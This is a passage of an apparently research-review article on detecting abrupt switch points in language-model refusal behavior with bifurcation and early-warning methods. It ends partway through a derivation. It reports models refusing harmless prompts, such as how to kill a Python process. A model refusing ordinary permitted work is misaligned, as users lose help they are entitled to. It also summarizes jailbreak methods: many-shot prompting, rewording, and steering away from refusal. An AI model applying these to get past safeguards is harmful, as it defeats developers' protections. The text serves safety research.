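# Finding abrupt behavioral switch points in AI policies with dynamical systems methods

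## What a switch point is and how it can be recognized

Large language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the companies that release them train them to decline some requests. A single word can change whether a model declines. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added one word to the end of each of 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, almost never refused. The model refused 2% of the time or less with nine of the ten neutral words they tried, but 26% to 58% of the time with "pornographic", "antisemitic" or any of eight similar words.

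In almost all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the question, so the word arguably changed the request. A cleaner experiment replaces a word that already contributes to the sentence's meaning with a synonym. Zhang and colleagues also tried this on harmless prompts that their models refused, and the refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Swapping an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points. Some of the synonyms were imperfect. Two other models, used as judges, accepted 61% and 79% of the swaps as the same request. On the swaps that both accepted, the refusal rate still fell by 2 to 16 points.

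A model's *policy* is the rule that turns an input into a probability distribution over outputs or actions. Zhang and colleagues count a response as a *refusal* if it contains a sentence in which the assistant says that it cannot, will not or may not do what was asked. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to decline. The *refusal boundary* is the set of inputs or internal states at which a model is about equally likely to refuse or comply. It lies between the prompts that the model nearly always refuses and those it nearly always answers.

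A *switch point* is a value of an input, context or setting at which the dominant behavior changes within a narrow range. The change may be continuous or discontinuous, and the main difficulty is determining which. To find a switch point, a researcher varies one quantity, the *control parameter*, and records another, the *order parameter*, that shows which behavior is dominant. For refusal, the natural order parameter is the probability of refusing. The control parameter might be the number of examples in the prompt, or the strength of *activation steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it runs.

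Both terms come from physics. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, give the example of water, whose density jumps at the boiling point. In language models, they varied the sampling temperature (which controls how random the choice of the next token is), the amount of training and a number in the prompt. Their simplest prompt was "T is larger than 42. True or False?", with a whole number in place of T. The output of Mistral-7B-Instruct changed sharply around 42 and hardly at all elsewhere, as it should. Models without instruction training showed no change at any number.

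Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time according to a rule, has three tools that might find switch points. *Bifurcation analysis* finds where stable states appear and vanish. *Early-warning signals* are statistics that indicate a transition is near. A *sensitivity map* records how much a small change alters behavior at many points of the input or internal state. How useful each tool is depends on the kind of change.

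### A jump from lost stability

A single equation is enough to produce a true jump:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here r is the control parameter and x is the order parameter. The system behaves like a ball rolling through thick syrup in a landscape with two valleys, and changing r tilts the landscape. At r = 0, the ball can rest in one valley at x = −1 or in the other at x = 1. Both points are *attractors*, which are states (or repeating cycles) that a system returns to after a small disturbance. The ball can also rest on the ridge between the valleys, at x = 0, but that point is unstable.

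Resting points satisfy r = x³ − x and are stable where 1 − 3x² is negative, which is when x is more than 1/√3 (about 0.58) from zero. If the ball starts in the left valley and r rises slowly from 0, the valley floor moves from x = −1 toward −0.58 while the ridge moves left to meet it. They meet at r = 2/(3√3), about 0.385. Beyond that value the left valley disappears, and the ball moves from x = −0.58 to the only remaining resting point, at about 1.15.

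A *bifurcation* is a change in the number or stability of a system's attractors as a control parameter varies. This particular one is a *fold*, or saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable state meets an unstable one and both vanish.

When r is lowered again, the ball stays in the right valley past 0.385, because that valley still exists. It leaves only when r reaches −0.385, where x drops from 0.58 to −1.15. Between these two values, the system can be in either state depending on its history, which is called *hysteresis*. If refusal in a long conversation worked this way, a user who had pressed a model past its switch point could then reduce the pressure considerably and the model would still comply.

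Some warning signs also appear before a fold. A small displacement from the resting state shrinks in proportion to exp(−αt), where the recovery rate α is 3x² − 1. If small random kicks of strength σ keep disturbing the system, its variance around the resting state is σ²/2α, and the correlation between its state now and its state a time Δ later is exp(−αΔ). *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) uses these formulas and takes the same two-valley landscape, with the sign of the control parameter reversed, as a model relevant to tipping in the climate. The values on the lower branch are as follows.

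| r | Resting state x | Recovery rate α | Variance, relative to r = 0 | Autocorrelation over one time unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 0.86 | 2.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.19 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

A small disturbance shrinks by half in 0.35 time units at r = 0, but takes about 3.7 at r = 0.38. This slower recovery is called *critical slowing down*. As the pull back to rest weakens, the effects of random disturbances accumulate, which increases the variance. Each state also becomes more like the one before it, which increases the autocorrelation.

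Most of the rise in variance that warns of a fold happens close to the fold. At r = 0.3, the system has covered more than three quarters of the distance to the fold, but the variance has only a little more than doubled. Increasing r by another 0.08 multiplies the variance by 4.5. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, gives the general rule that variance grows as one over the square root of the remaining distance to a fold, so the distance has to shrink to a quarter for the variance to double.

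The formulas also depend on conditions that real systems may not meet. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen require the noise to fluctuate much faster than the system recovers, and the system to recover much faster than the control parameter moves. They also show that if the measured quantity lies only partly along the direction that is losing stability, steady fluctuations in other directions can hide the signal until the system is very near the jump. Noise can also carry the state over the ridge before r reaches 0.385.

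### A steep curve without a jump

Compare the logistic curve

p = 1/(1 + exp(−ku))

where p could be the probability of refusal, u a prompt's signed distance from the refusal boundary, and k the steepness. The probability climbs from 10% to 90% over a distance of 2 ln 9/k, or 4.39/k. If k is 100, the whole change fits inside 0.044, and an experimenter who moves u in steps of 0.1 will see a cliff. Smaller steps turn the cliff back into a slope. Each u has exactly one p, the same whether u arrived there from above or below, and no state loses its stability along the way. A continuous change of this sort, however steep, is a *smooth crossover*.

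In its last step, a language model gives every candidate token a score z and picks one with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If the only candidates are a token that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer, the probability of the refusing token is exactly this logistic curve in the difference between the two scores, with k = 1/T. Lowering the temperature steepens the curve. At T = 0 the model always picks the token with the higher score, so the curve becomes a step even if the scores themselves change smoothly.

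Smooth crossovers can also produce what looks like an early-warning signal. If each refusal is coded as 1 and each answer as 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusal. The variance nearly triples on the way to a smooth boundary, from 0.09 at p = 0.1 to 0.25 at p = 0.5, which is a larger relative increase than the fold shows between r = 0 and r = 0.3. The autocorrelation does not rise, however, because fresh responses to the same prompt are independent draws.

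### Jumps that come from the measurement

Suppose the probability of refusal rises steadily from 30% to 70%, and a researcher labels each prompt by the majority of eleven sampled responses. The label is "refuses" 8% of the time when the probability is 30%, and 92% of the time when it is 70%. With many more samples, the label changes almost exactly where the probability crosses 50%, and the researcher may report a discontinuity that the voting rule produced.

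Temperature 0 has a similar effect, because a narrow lead for refusal and an overwhelming one can produce the same label. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 harmful requests to five models at temperature 0, each in its original form and in four reformulations meant to preserve its meaning. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests drew a safe response in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one reformulation. When they sent the original wording five times to two of the models, none of the 370 requests became newly unsafe, although the text of 98% of one model's repeated responses differed. These results are good evidence that wording rather than chance caused the flips, but they are not evidence of a jump, because the labels don't show how large the lead for refusal was.

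The best-known version of this argument concerns capabilities. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", skills that small models lacked and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness came from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L. When p rises from 0.6 to 0.9 on a five-token answer, the chance of an exact match goes from 8% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls gradually from 2 to 0.5.

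They then tested the idea on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The larger models seemed to acquire multiplication and addition abruptly when their outputs were scored by exact match, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by the number of token edits needed to correct them. Testing with more questions also showed that the small models' accuracy had been above zero all along. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the hand-labeled emergent abilities appeared under two metrics: exact string match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

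The point about sample size also applies to refusal. If a model refuses a prompt 3% of the time, ten responses to that prompt have a 74% chance of containing no refusals.

One of several replies, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), rescored model checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, a continuous measure of prediction error. Performance still improved sharply only after the pre-training loss (the model's average error in predicting text) fell below a threshold. This is evidence against the change being purely a rounding effect, but a steep, smooth crossover could produce the same pattern.

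*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes something closer to two distinct states. It compares models trained on addition with different random seeds, scoring each by its worst loss on any single token. Although this measure is continuous, the runs fall into clusters.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a different reply, which is that people often care about the nonlinear metric in the first place. That seems right for refusal, where someone with a dangerous request either gets usable help or does not. The step is then important even if it is not a bifurcation.

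In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. They consider it an open question which of the rest reflect a real change of mechanism. They add that a total can change sharply while each part changes gradually, so a sharp curve, even under a good metric, does not show that any one part changed sharply.

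Labels with too few categories can also hide intermediate behavior. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports a model's responses to "How can I kill a Python process?", an ordinary question about stopping a program. The control parameter was the share of fine-tuning data that contained "safety reflection", in which the model considers the request before answering. At a share of 0, the model replied that it could not assist with "illegal or harmful activities". At 0.5, it advised against killing the process and suggested a restart instead. At 1, it named the command. Under a yes-or-no refusal label, the 0.5 response counts as either a refusal or an answer, so the labels show a switch between two adjacent settings.

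### Five tests

No one of these tests settles the matter alone, and some of them fail to apply in some settings.

1. Take finer steps across the change. A smooth crossover spreads out into a slope and a fold does not. The obstacle is that many control parameters come in lumps: there is no whole number between 42 and 43, and no halfway point between two synonyms. Researchers can sometimes substitute a continuous quantity. Zhang and colleagues added a "refusal" vector to the internal state of Qwen3.5-4B in varying doses, and refusal of harmless prompts fell steadily, from a drop of 3 points at a dose of −0.5 to 22 points at −3. That looks like a slope.

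2. Sweep the control parameter up and then down, carrying the system's state along. Two different switch values indicate hysteresis. The sweep has to be slow, since any system that takes time to respond will lag behind a fast one.

3. Check for two outcomes that each survive disturbance at the same parameter value. It is not enough that repeated runs fall into two groups, because a coin does that. Each outcome must come back after a small push.

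4. Look for slower recovery beforehand. Ideally one disturbs the system and times its return; otherwise rising variance together with rising autocorrelation has to serve. A negative result is weak evidence, for the reasons that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give. A positive one has limits too. Noise that merely gets stronger will raise the variance with no bifurcation near, as Masuda points out, and variance also diverges ahead of bifurcations in which the state changes continuously. Slowing down indicates that stability is weakening, which is not the same as a coming jump.

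5. Predict unseen cases. A researcher fits a method on some prompts or training runs and forecasts where new ones will switch. Zhang and colleagues scored words by how far each moved the model's internal state on 48 prompts. On 64 new prompts the scores ranked 40 words by their effect on refusal with a correlation of 0.92. Success here shows that a method is useful whichever kind of change is present, so it cannot tell a fold from a crossover.

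Hysteresis and two states that each survive disturbance are the strongest evidence for a fold, and they are also the most work to establish.

### Layers, generation and training

Which tests make sense depends on what counts as time. A language model passes a prompt once through a fixed stack of layers and outputs a distribution over the next token. Apart from rounding, the same prompt gives the same distribution regardless of what other prompts the model has processed. Upward and downward sweeps over separate prompts must therefore give the same results, so hysteresis cannot occur.

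One can treat depth as time and follow the internal state from layer to layer. In Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers, Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all of the shift a harm word causes along the refusal direction arises from layer 18 onward. But the network ends after a fixed number of layers, whether or not the state has settled. Whether particular components can bifurcate is a separate mathematical question.

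Each token a model generates becomes part of its input, so once a response has opened with a refusal, the model is continuing text that already refuses. This feedback could in principle keep a behavior in place. Earlier turns also stay in the context, so the results of a sweep within one conversation can depend on what came before, unlike those of a sweep that uses separate prompts.

How firmly an opening refusal holds has to be measured. *XSTest* (2023) tested Meta's Llama 2 on harmless prompts that contain alarming words. The model fully refused 38% of them and partially refused another 21.6%, mixing refusal with compliance. When asked about killing time at an airport, it declined to promote harmful activities but then listed ways to pass the time, so the loop did not sustain the refusal in that response.

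Training is the closest of the three to the textbook picture. The state is the model's weights, an update rule changes them slightly at every step, and the randomness of the data supplies the noise. Folds and slow recovery can both occur. Researchers have paid particular attention to *grokking*, in which a network that has already memorized its training data generalizes late and rapidly, and *emergent misalignment*, in which broadly harmful behavior appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples.

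Even in training, a sudden change in behavior does not always mean a sudden internal change. Barez and colleagues describe grokking as a case where the circuit that generalizes grows gradually while test accuracy stays flat, and the accuracy jumps only later. They also note that nearly all the evidence for such internal precursors is retrospective, because researchers used the finished model to work out what to measure.

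The three answers about the Python process came from separate models, each fine-tuned with a different share of reflection. Comparing separate runs cannot reveal hysteresis. Testing for it would require raising the share and then lowering it again while training a single model.

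## Which parts of a language model can change abruptly in theory

A language model first converts each token of the prompt into a vector called an *embedding*. Its layers then transform these vectors into scores that determine the probability of each possible next token. An abrupt change in behavior could arise in the layers, in the choice of a token, or in the loop that adds each chosen token to the input.

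### One pass through the network

The layers of a standard *dense* model, which uses all of its weights for every token, cannot produce a jump. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the model's final internal state is a real-analytic function of its weights and input vectors together. Such a function equals a convergent power series near every point, so it has no jumps or kinks. The proof shows that each component of the model is analytic. The projections are polynomials, attention uses exponentials, normalization divides by a square root that a small constant keeps above zero, and common activation functions such as GELU are analytic. A finite composition of analytic functions is analytic, so the final state is too. The final conversion of scores into probabilities is also analytic, so the probabilities vary smoothly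 as well.

An activation function with a corner, such as ReLU, puts kinks in the otherwise smooth curve but no jumps. Quantization, which stores numbers with fewer digits, makes the curve change in steps, which are usually very small.

Activation steering follows the rule, because adding a multiple of a fixed vector is an analytic operation. The rule also extends from single tokens to whole responses. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the probability of refusal is the sum over all responses that count as refusals. If responses have a maximum length, this sum has finitely many terms. A dense model's refusal probability is therefore a smooth function of steering strength at any fixed temperature above zero. The gradual decline that Zhang and colleagues measured in Qwen3.5-4B fits this, although a far steeper curve would fit equally well. The argument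 assumes sampling from the full distribution. Many systems first discard unlikely tokens, and the probabilities can jump when a token crosses the cutoff.

Smooth curves can be very steep. *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) replaced one word of a question about a thing's color with a blend of three embeddings: half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky". Over six such triples and ten wordings, the average was 99.5% red, where a faithful blend would have given 50%. Across 325 different blends, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B gave nearly pure answers almost everywhere, with narrow boundaries between the colors.

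Training accounts for much of this steepness. Backour scored how well the last layer preserves a blend of two words, from 1 for exact preservation to 0 for a hard threshold at the midpoint. The score fell from 0.63 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model tested (0.8 billion parameters) to 0.13 in the largest (27 billion). Networks of the same shapes with random weights scored 0.82 and 0.61, respectively. When moving between two inputs in coarse steps, the change is therefore more likely to look abrupt in a larger model.

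### Ties and routing

Discontinuous jumps arise where a system compares numbers and keeps only the largest. The simplest case is picking the top token at temperature 0, and a 200-token response contains 200 such choices. If the top tokens are nearly tied at any of these steps, a small change in the input can flip the choice and change the context for every later token.

*Mixture-of-experts* models have a second kind of comparison inside the network. A layer has many small blocks, called experts, instead of one large block. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the k highest-scoring ones run. The layer's output is the average of their outputs, weighted in proportion to exp(score). Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that the output varies smoothly with the input wherever the set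 of selected experts stays the same, and can jump where the set changes.

At the boundary where one expert replaces another, the two have equal scores, so they get the same weight g, and the other weights do not change. The output therefore jumps by g times the difference between the two experts' outputs. Since g is the smallest of the k active experts' weights, which add up to 1, it is at most 1/k. With eight active experts, a swap replaces at most an eighth of the layer's output, and there is no jump if the two experts produce the same output for that input.

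Exact ties between experts have zero volume in the space of inputs, so a randomly chosen input almost never sits on one, but a moving input can cross one. Tran Huu and colleagues modeled the input as a particle in random motion and proved that it reaches a boundary with probability one, and that the first boundary it meets is a tie between just two experts. By their bound, the chance that the particle has reached a boundary is at least 32% by the time the typical spread of its motion equals the distance to the nearest one. They also proposed making the layer continuous by gradually blending in experts whose scores are close to the cutoff.

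They did not study refusal, and later layers may shrink or enlarge a routing jump. Routing also cannot explain the single-word flips in Qwen3.5-4B, because that model is dense.

### Paths between prompts

Prompts are discrete, so the claim that refusal is discontinuous in the prompt has no meaning until someone specifies a path or a distance between prompts. One possible path is a straight line between the embeddings of two prompts. In a dense model, the probability of refusal changes smoothly along that line, though the change can still be steep. A different path between the same two prompts may cross the refusal boundary at a different place or with a different steepness. The points between the two prompts don't correspond to any text a user can send, so a steep change there is better evidence about the network than about the risk from real prompts.

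Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between two prompts of equal length as the share of tokens that differ, in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. They proved that for any tolerance ε > 0 there is a share δ > 0 such that changing at most that share of a prompt's tokens, while keeping the last token, changes the output probabilities by at most ε. The same δ works for prompts of every length. The proof requires the numbers that encode token positions to be bounded, which they consider true of most modern models.

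To test this, they asked several models to continue a string of 190 zeros after changing some of the digits. Changing one digit never altered the next token, and changing nine altered it in only two of the models. Changes near the end of the string had the most effect.

This kind of continuity does little to rule out abrupt changes in behavior on short prompts. Changing one word in a ten-word request changes a tenth of the text, which may be far more than δ, and the theorem gives no useful value for δ. The theorem is therefore compatible with the swings in refusal that Zhang and colleagues produced by changing a single word.

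### A two-token loop

Feedback can turn a smooth function into a system with a bifurcation. Suppose that there are only two candidate tokens, A and B. Instead of choosing one, the system feeds back a blend with a share p of A's embedding and 1 − p of B's. Suppose also that each token favors its own repetition equally strongly, and that the score difference changes in proportion to the blend. The next share of A is then

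p' = 1/(1 + exp(−K(2p − 1)))

where K is the strength of the feedback. After pure A, the log-odds of A over B are K, and after pure B they are −K.

An even blend always reproduces itself, because p = 1/2 gives p' = 1/2. Whether it is stable depends on the slope of the function there, which is K/2. A small deviation shrinks at every step if K is below 2, so the loop settles at one half, but it grows if K is above 2. At K = 3, the deviation grows by about half at each step until the loop approaches 0.07 or 0.93. Both points are stable because the slope there is about 0.39.

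| Step | K = 1, start at 0.90 | K = 3, start at 0.51 | K = 3, start at 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.510 | 0.490 |
| 5 | 0.512 | 0.575 | 0.425 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.852 | 0.148 |
| 15 | 0.500 | 0.928 | 0.072 |

The bifurcation at K = 2 is a *pitchfork*, in which one stable state becomes unstable and two new stable states branch off from it. The new states start at one half and move apart gradually, so there is no jump. At K = 2.01 they are at about 0.44 and 0.56.

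Adding a bias b toward A while holding K at 3 produces a jump. The exponent becomes −(b + K(2p − 1)). As b rises from 0, the lower stable state moves up from 0.07 and the unstable state moves down from 0.5. They meet at p = 0.21 when b reaches 0.415, and both vanish. The loop then moves to the only remaining state, at 0.96. It returns to the lower state only when b falls to −0.415. This is the fold, with the same hysteresis as in the two-valley landscape.

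Backour derived an equivalent equation to explain why models fail to preserve blends, and measured K and b in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B on 1,000 questions. K was mostly above 2, and b was much smaller. Blends that started just above and just below one half quickly moved to opposite extremes. However, he mixed the two pure tokens' scores himself, so these runs assumed proportional scores. They show how large K is in real models, but not whether the whole network follows the equation.

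The jump also appears only in the limit of infinitely many steps. After any finite number of steps, the loop's state is still a smooth function of its starting state and settings. At K = 3, the slope at the midpoint is 1.5 after one step, 58 after ten and more than 3,000 after twenty.

Ordinary generation differs in a more important way, because it feeds back a sampled token instead of the blend. If the next token depends only on the last one, the two-token loop becomes a random process that switches between A and B. At K = 3 with no bias, it stays on the same token for about 21 steps on average. The long-run share of A rises smoothly with b, from 31% at b = −0.415 to 69% at b = 0.415, with no fold, although this is the range in which the blended loop has two stable states. A behavior could last much longer in a real conversation, where the next token depends on more than the last one, but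 a bifurcation in the blended loop is not evidence of one in sampled text.

### Bifurcations in released models

Some recent inference methods, such as Soft Thinking, do feed blends of token embeddings back into the model. Soft Thinking replaces each intermediate token of a model's reasoning with an average of embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, turned this method into a system simple enough for bifurcation analysis. Most of the paper's detailed work used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters.

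The prompt is fixed: an instruction that the model is an AI talking with another AI and has complete freedom, followed by the user message "Hello!". After it comes a single slot that holds a vector x. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the weighted average of all token embeddings, the *soft token*, becomes the new x in the same slot. In symbols,

F(x) = Eᵀ softmax(z(x)/T)

where E is the table of embeddings, z(x) the scores and T the temperature. The state has 896 dimensions. The control parameters are T and the strength α of a steering vector, which Jones made by subtracting the model's average internal state on neutral sentences from its average on philosophical ones. At α = 0.07, steering adds 7% of the length of a typical internal vector.

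The derivative of F shows how a small change in x grows or shrinks in one step. It is a product of three factors:

DF(x) = (1/T) · Σ · J

J is the network's *Jacobian*, the matrix that gives the change in the final internal state for a small change in x. Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's own probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, Σ is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is largest when the tokens are evenly matched and vanishes when one dominates. (The formula applies to models that use one table of embeddings for both input and output. Otherwise, Σ becomes a cross-covariance of the two tables.)

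The formula helps locate abrupt behavior. Jones proved that at a high enough temperature, the factor 1/T makes every difference shrink and the loop has a single stable state. At low temperature, 1/T is large, but wherever one token clearly leads, Σ shrinks toward zero faster than 1/T grows, and the loop approaches one that always picks the top token. Near a tie between leading tokens, the product instead grows like 1/T.

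Between these extremes the loop can be *chaotic*, meaning here that nearby states separate exponentially on average and no repeating cycle was detected. In four sweeps without steering, chaos appeared only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9. Steering produced chaos at lower temperatures, mainly by making tokens compete. Compared with nearly unsteered runs at the same temperature, differences between nearby states in chaotic runs grew much more in the step from the final internal state to the soft token, but almost the same amount inside the network. Random vectors of the same length produced at least as much chaos as the steering vector, so the vector's meaning was not essential.

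**Folds.** At a temperature of about 0.77, one stable cycle alternates between two soft tokens whose most probable words are "is" and "it". As α rises to 0.0628, this cycle meets an unstable one and both disappear. Near the fold, the motion along the critical direction follows

u' = u + aε + bu²

where u is the position, ε is how far α has passed the fold, and one update covers a full cycle of two tokens. The coefficients a and b come from the network's first and second derivatives, with no fitting. They have the same sign, so past the fold both terms push the same way. Close to the fold, however, the push is tiny near u = 0, and the loop lingers where the old cycle used to be. From one end of this slow region to the other, the formula predicted 144 updates at ε = 0.000003 and 14 at ε = 0.0001, and the network took exactly that many.

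Jones then located four new folds and set the forecasts before running the test trajectories. The continuous-motion version of the formula came within one update of the measured passage time in 42 of 48 cases. It was the secondary forecast in the first stage, where it succeeded in 24 of 24 cases, and the primary forecast in the second, where it succeeded in 18 of 24. The six misses all came from one fold, where the forecasts were off by 3% to 5%. This is strong evidence that bifurcation theory describes the loop quantitatively. The calculation can't serve as an early-warning signal, because it requires the model's weights and a fold that someone has already found. The results also show that a short test can mislead, because just past the fold the loop can keep writing "is it" for nearly 300 tokens even though the cycle no longer exists.

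**Period doubling.** In another region, the loop repeats a blank line, "The" and "existence". As α changes, this three-step cycle becomes unstable and is replaced by a six-step cycle, then a twelve-step cycle, and the doubling continues until the behavior is chaotic. Jones located nine doublings. The ratio between successive distances separating them reached 4.6688, very close to Feigenbaum's constant, 4.6692, which a wide class of simple systems shares. Distinct behaviors can therefore occupy ever narrower ranges of steering strength, and a coarse sweep will miss most of them.

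The change does not always show in the text. The doubled cycles have the same most probable tokens as the original cycle and differ only in the probabilities. Along one line of settings with a different steering vector, 65 of 182 chaotic runs repeated the same sequence of most probable tokens for all 2,000 measured steps. Using the most probable token as the order parameter would have mislabeled those runs as periodic.

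Simulations round their numbers, so they cannot settle whether an exact cycle exists. Jones therefore used interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed bounds on the result of each calculation, and proved that the full model has a stable eight-step cycle at one setting. At another setting, it has both a stable two-step cycle and a stable three-step cycle. With identical weights, prompt, temperature and steering, the loop can repeat either "is it" or "The existence" forever, depending on where it starts. This meets the test of two outcomes that each survive disturbance. The proof guarantees a return to each cycle only from points extremely close to it, but simulations found both families of behavior at about a fifth of the settings in a wider region.

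**Rounding.** A graphics processor can produce slightly different numbers for the same request depending on which other requests it handles at the same time, because the order of additions changes and this affects rounding. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice in high precision, changing only this batch layout. The text differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones. When the layout stayed the same, repeated runs were identical to the last bit. Stable cycles shrink rounding errors, while chaotic motion amplifies them. At bfloat16, a lower precision, even the periodic runs separated within a few steps.

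Rounding can also change the answers of a practical system. With Soft Thinking on Qwen2.5-7B, changing the batch layout altered the answers to 21% of 256 school mathematics problems, compared with 2.3% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning at temperature 0. But blending may not be the cause. When the same procedure fed back only the most probable token, 17.6% of the answers changed, and Jones could not statistically distinguish this from the result with blends.

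Broader scans covered models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Changing the temperature alone made eleven of fourteen dense models chaotic. With steering, Llama-3.3-70B became chaotic in about a fifth of the tested settings. Chaos therefore also occurs in large models, but the folds, period doublings and proofs come almost entirely from the smallest model.

This loop is very different from a deployed chatbot because its prompt never changes and it retains one vector instead of a growing context. Jones did not test refusal or any other safety property. Two of the experiments also suggest that ordinary generation behaves differently. Averaging 8 sampled tokens instead of taking the exact expected embedding cut the time spent near a vanished cycle from 120 steps to about 8, consistent with how sampling smooths the two-token loop. In Qwen2.5-7B, prompts that gave a chaotic loop were no harder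 to answer by ordinary sampling once the analysis accounted for difficulty. However, a longer memory may make chaos more likely, because the same model was chaotic at more of the tested temperatures when it took in its last 8 or 16 soft tokens.

Jones recommends treating steering strength like the control parameter of any nonlinear system, and expecting behavior near boundaries to depend on history. The evidence supports this for systems that feed blends back, but for ordinary chatbots it is a hypothesis. Someone could test it by gradually raising and then lowering the strength within one conversation.

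### Tasks that call for a jump

Another argument is based on the task rather than the network. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) consider a vehicle that must pass an obstacle in the middle of the road in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The vehicle should steer left from the left side of the road and right from the right side. A continuous policy that does both must steer straight ahead somewhere in between. In their simulations, standard continuous policies did this near the center line and violated the safety constraint. A small robot with a continuous policy also hit the obstacle when it started from the center.

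They proved that no continuous policy can reproduce the best solution if that solution passes the obstacle on different sides from different starting points. They also proved that a continuous policy may still be safe, because it can always pass on the left, even when that route is longer. The crashes on the road therefore resulted from training, since continuity did not make them unavoidable.

The stronger result is that no continuous policy is safe from every starting point when the starting points form a closed loop around the obstacle. Suppose a continuous policy brought all of them safely to the goal by a deadline. Nearby starts would stay near each other, so the loop would move through free space like a rubber band and end up inside the goal region, where it could shrink to a point. But a rubber band around a post cannot shrink to a point without crossing the post, so at least one start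 must lead to a collision.

Zou and colleagues' proof assumes that the vehicle's motion responds continuously to its controls, that the safety constraint is absolute, that the vehicle reaches the goal by the deadline from every starting point, and that the goal region has no hole. It also assumes that the policy is a fixed function of the current state. Without the deadline, a vehicle at the dividing point could stop. Even when every assumption holds, a steep continuous policy may fail only in a tiny region. In the simulations, the starting points that led to failure were within about a centimeter of the center line, so random testing rarely finds them.

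Randomization lets vehicles avoid the obstacle without any jump in the policy's probabilities. Suppose that the goal is east of the obstacle. Vehicles that start to the north or south go around on that side. Those that start almost due west pick a side at random and keep to it, with odds that shift continuously from all north to all south as the starting point moves south. No vehicle collides, and only the sampled choice changes abruptly. The vehicle needs some memory of its choice, because redrawing at every instant would average out to driving straight at the obstacle.

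The rubber-band argument still applies to a policy with memory but no randomness if the memory starts out the same for every vehicle and updates continuously. The argument only needs the position at each later moment to be a continuous function of the starting position, and under these conditions it is. A memory that switches abruptly would avoid the argument, but the jump would then be in the memory. The method Zou and colleagues propose also contains a jump. Its network outputs smoothly varying probabilities for several maneuvers, but the vehicle takes the center of the most probable one, which can change abruptly.

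A language model that samples its responses already has the randomness and memory that the randomized solution requires. Its probability of complying can rise smoothly even though each response either refuses or complies, and the opening tokens stay in the context as a record of the choice. The need to avoid a bad compromise therefore does not force a discontinuity in the model's policy. It is also unclear what would correspond to the obstacle. Half of a dangerous recipe might be unacceptable to everyone, but a clarifying question or a safe partial answer also lies between refusal and compliance, and a model can move gradually from one to the other through such responses.

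## Experiments that vary context and steering in small steps

A continuous curve can have any steepness, so only experiments can show how abruptly a real model changes its behavior. Two control parameters are well suited to being varied in small steps: the number of examples in the prompt, which must be a whole number, and the strength of activation steering, which can take any value.

Interest in the number of examples grew out of research on attacks. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) placed hundreds of demonstrations of undesirable behavior in a single prompt to get a model to continue the pattern. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with up to 128 examples. The probability of the demonstrated behavior rose slowly at first, then quickly, and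 then leveled off. They added steering as a second control parameter and derived one formula for both steering and the number of examples.

### A formula for examples and steering

Their main experiments used five *personas*, or sets of attitudes: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 statements, and the model had to answer Yes or No to whether it would say each one. The persona's answer was Yes for half of them and No for the rest. The examples in the prompt were earlier questions with the persona's answers filled in. The order parameter was the probability that the model gave the persona's answer to a new question.

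The derivation treats this probability as the result of Bayesian inference between two hypotheses: c, that the persona is giving the answers, and c′, that it is not. For a prompt x, Bayes' rule gives

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The left side is the log-odds of the persona given the prompt. The first term on the right, b, is the log-odds before any examples. It is negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts by default.

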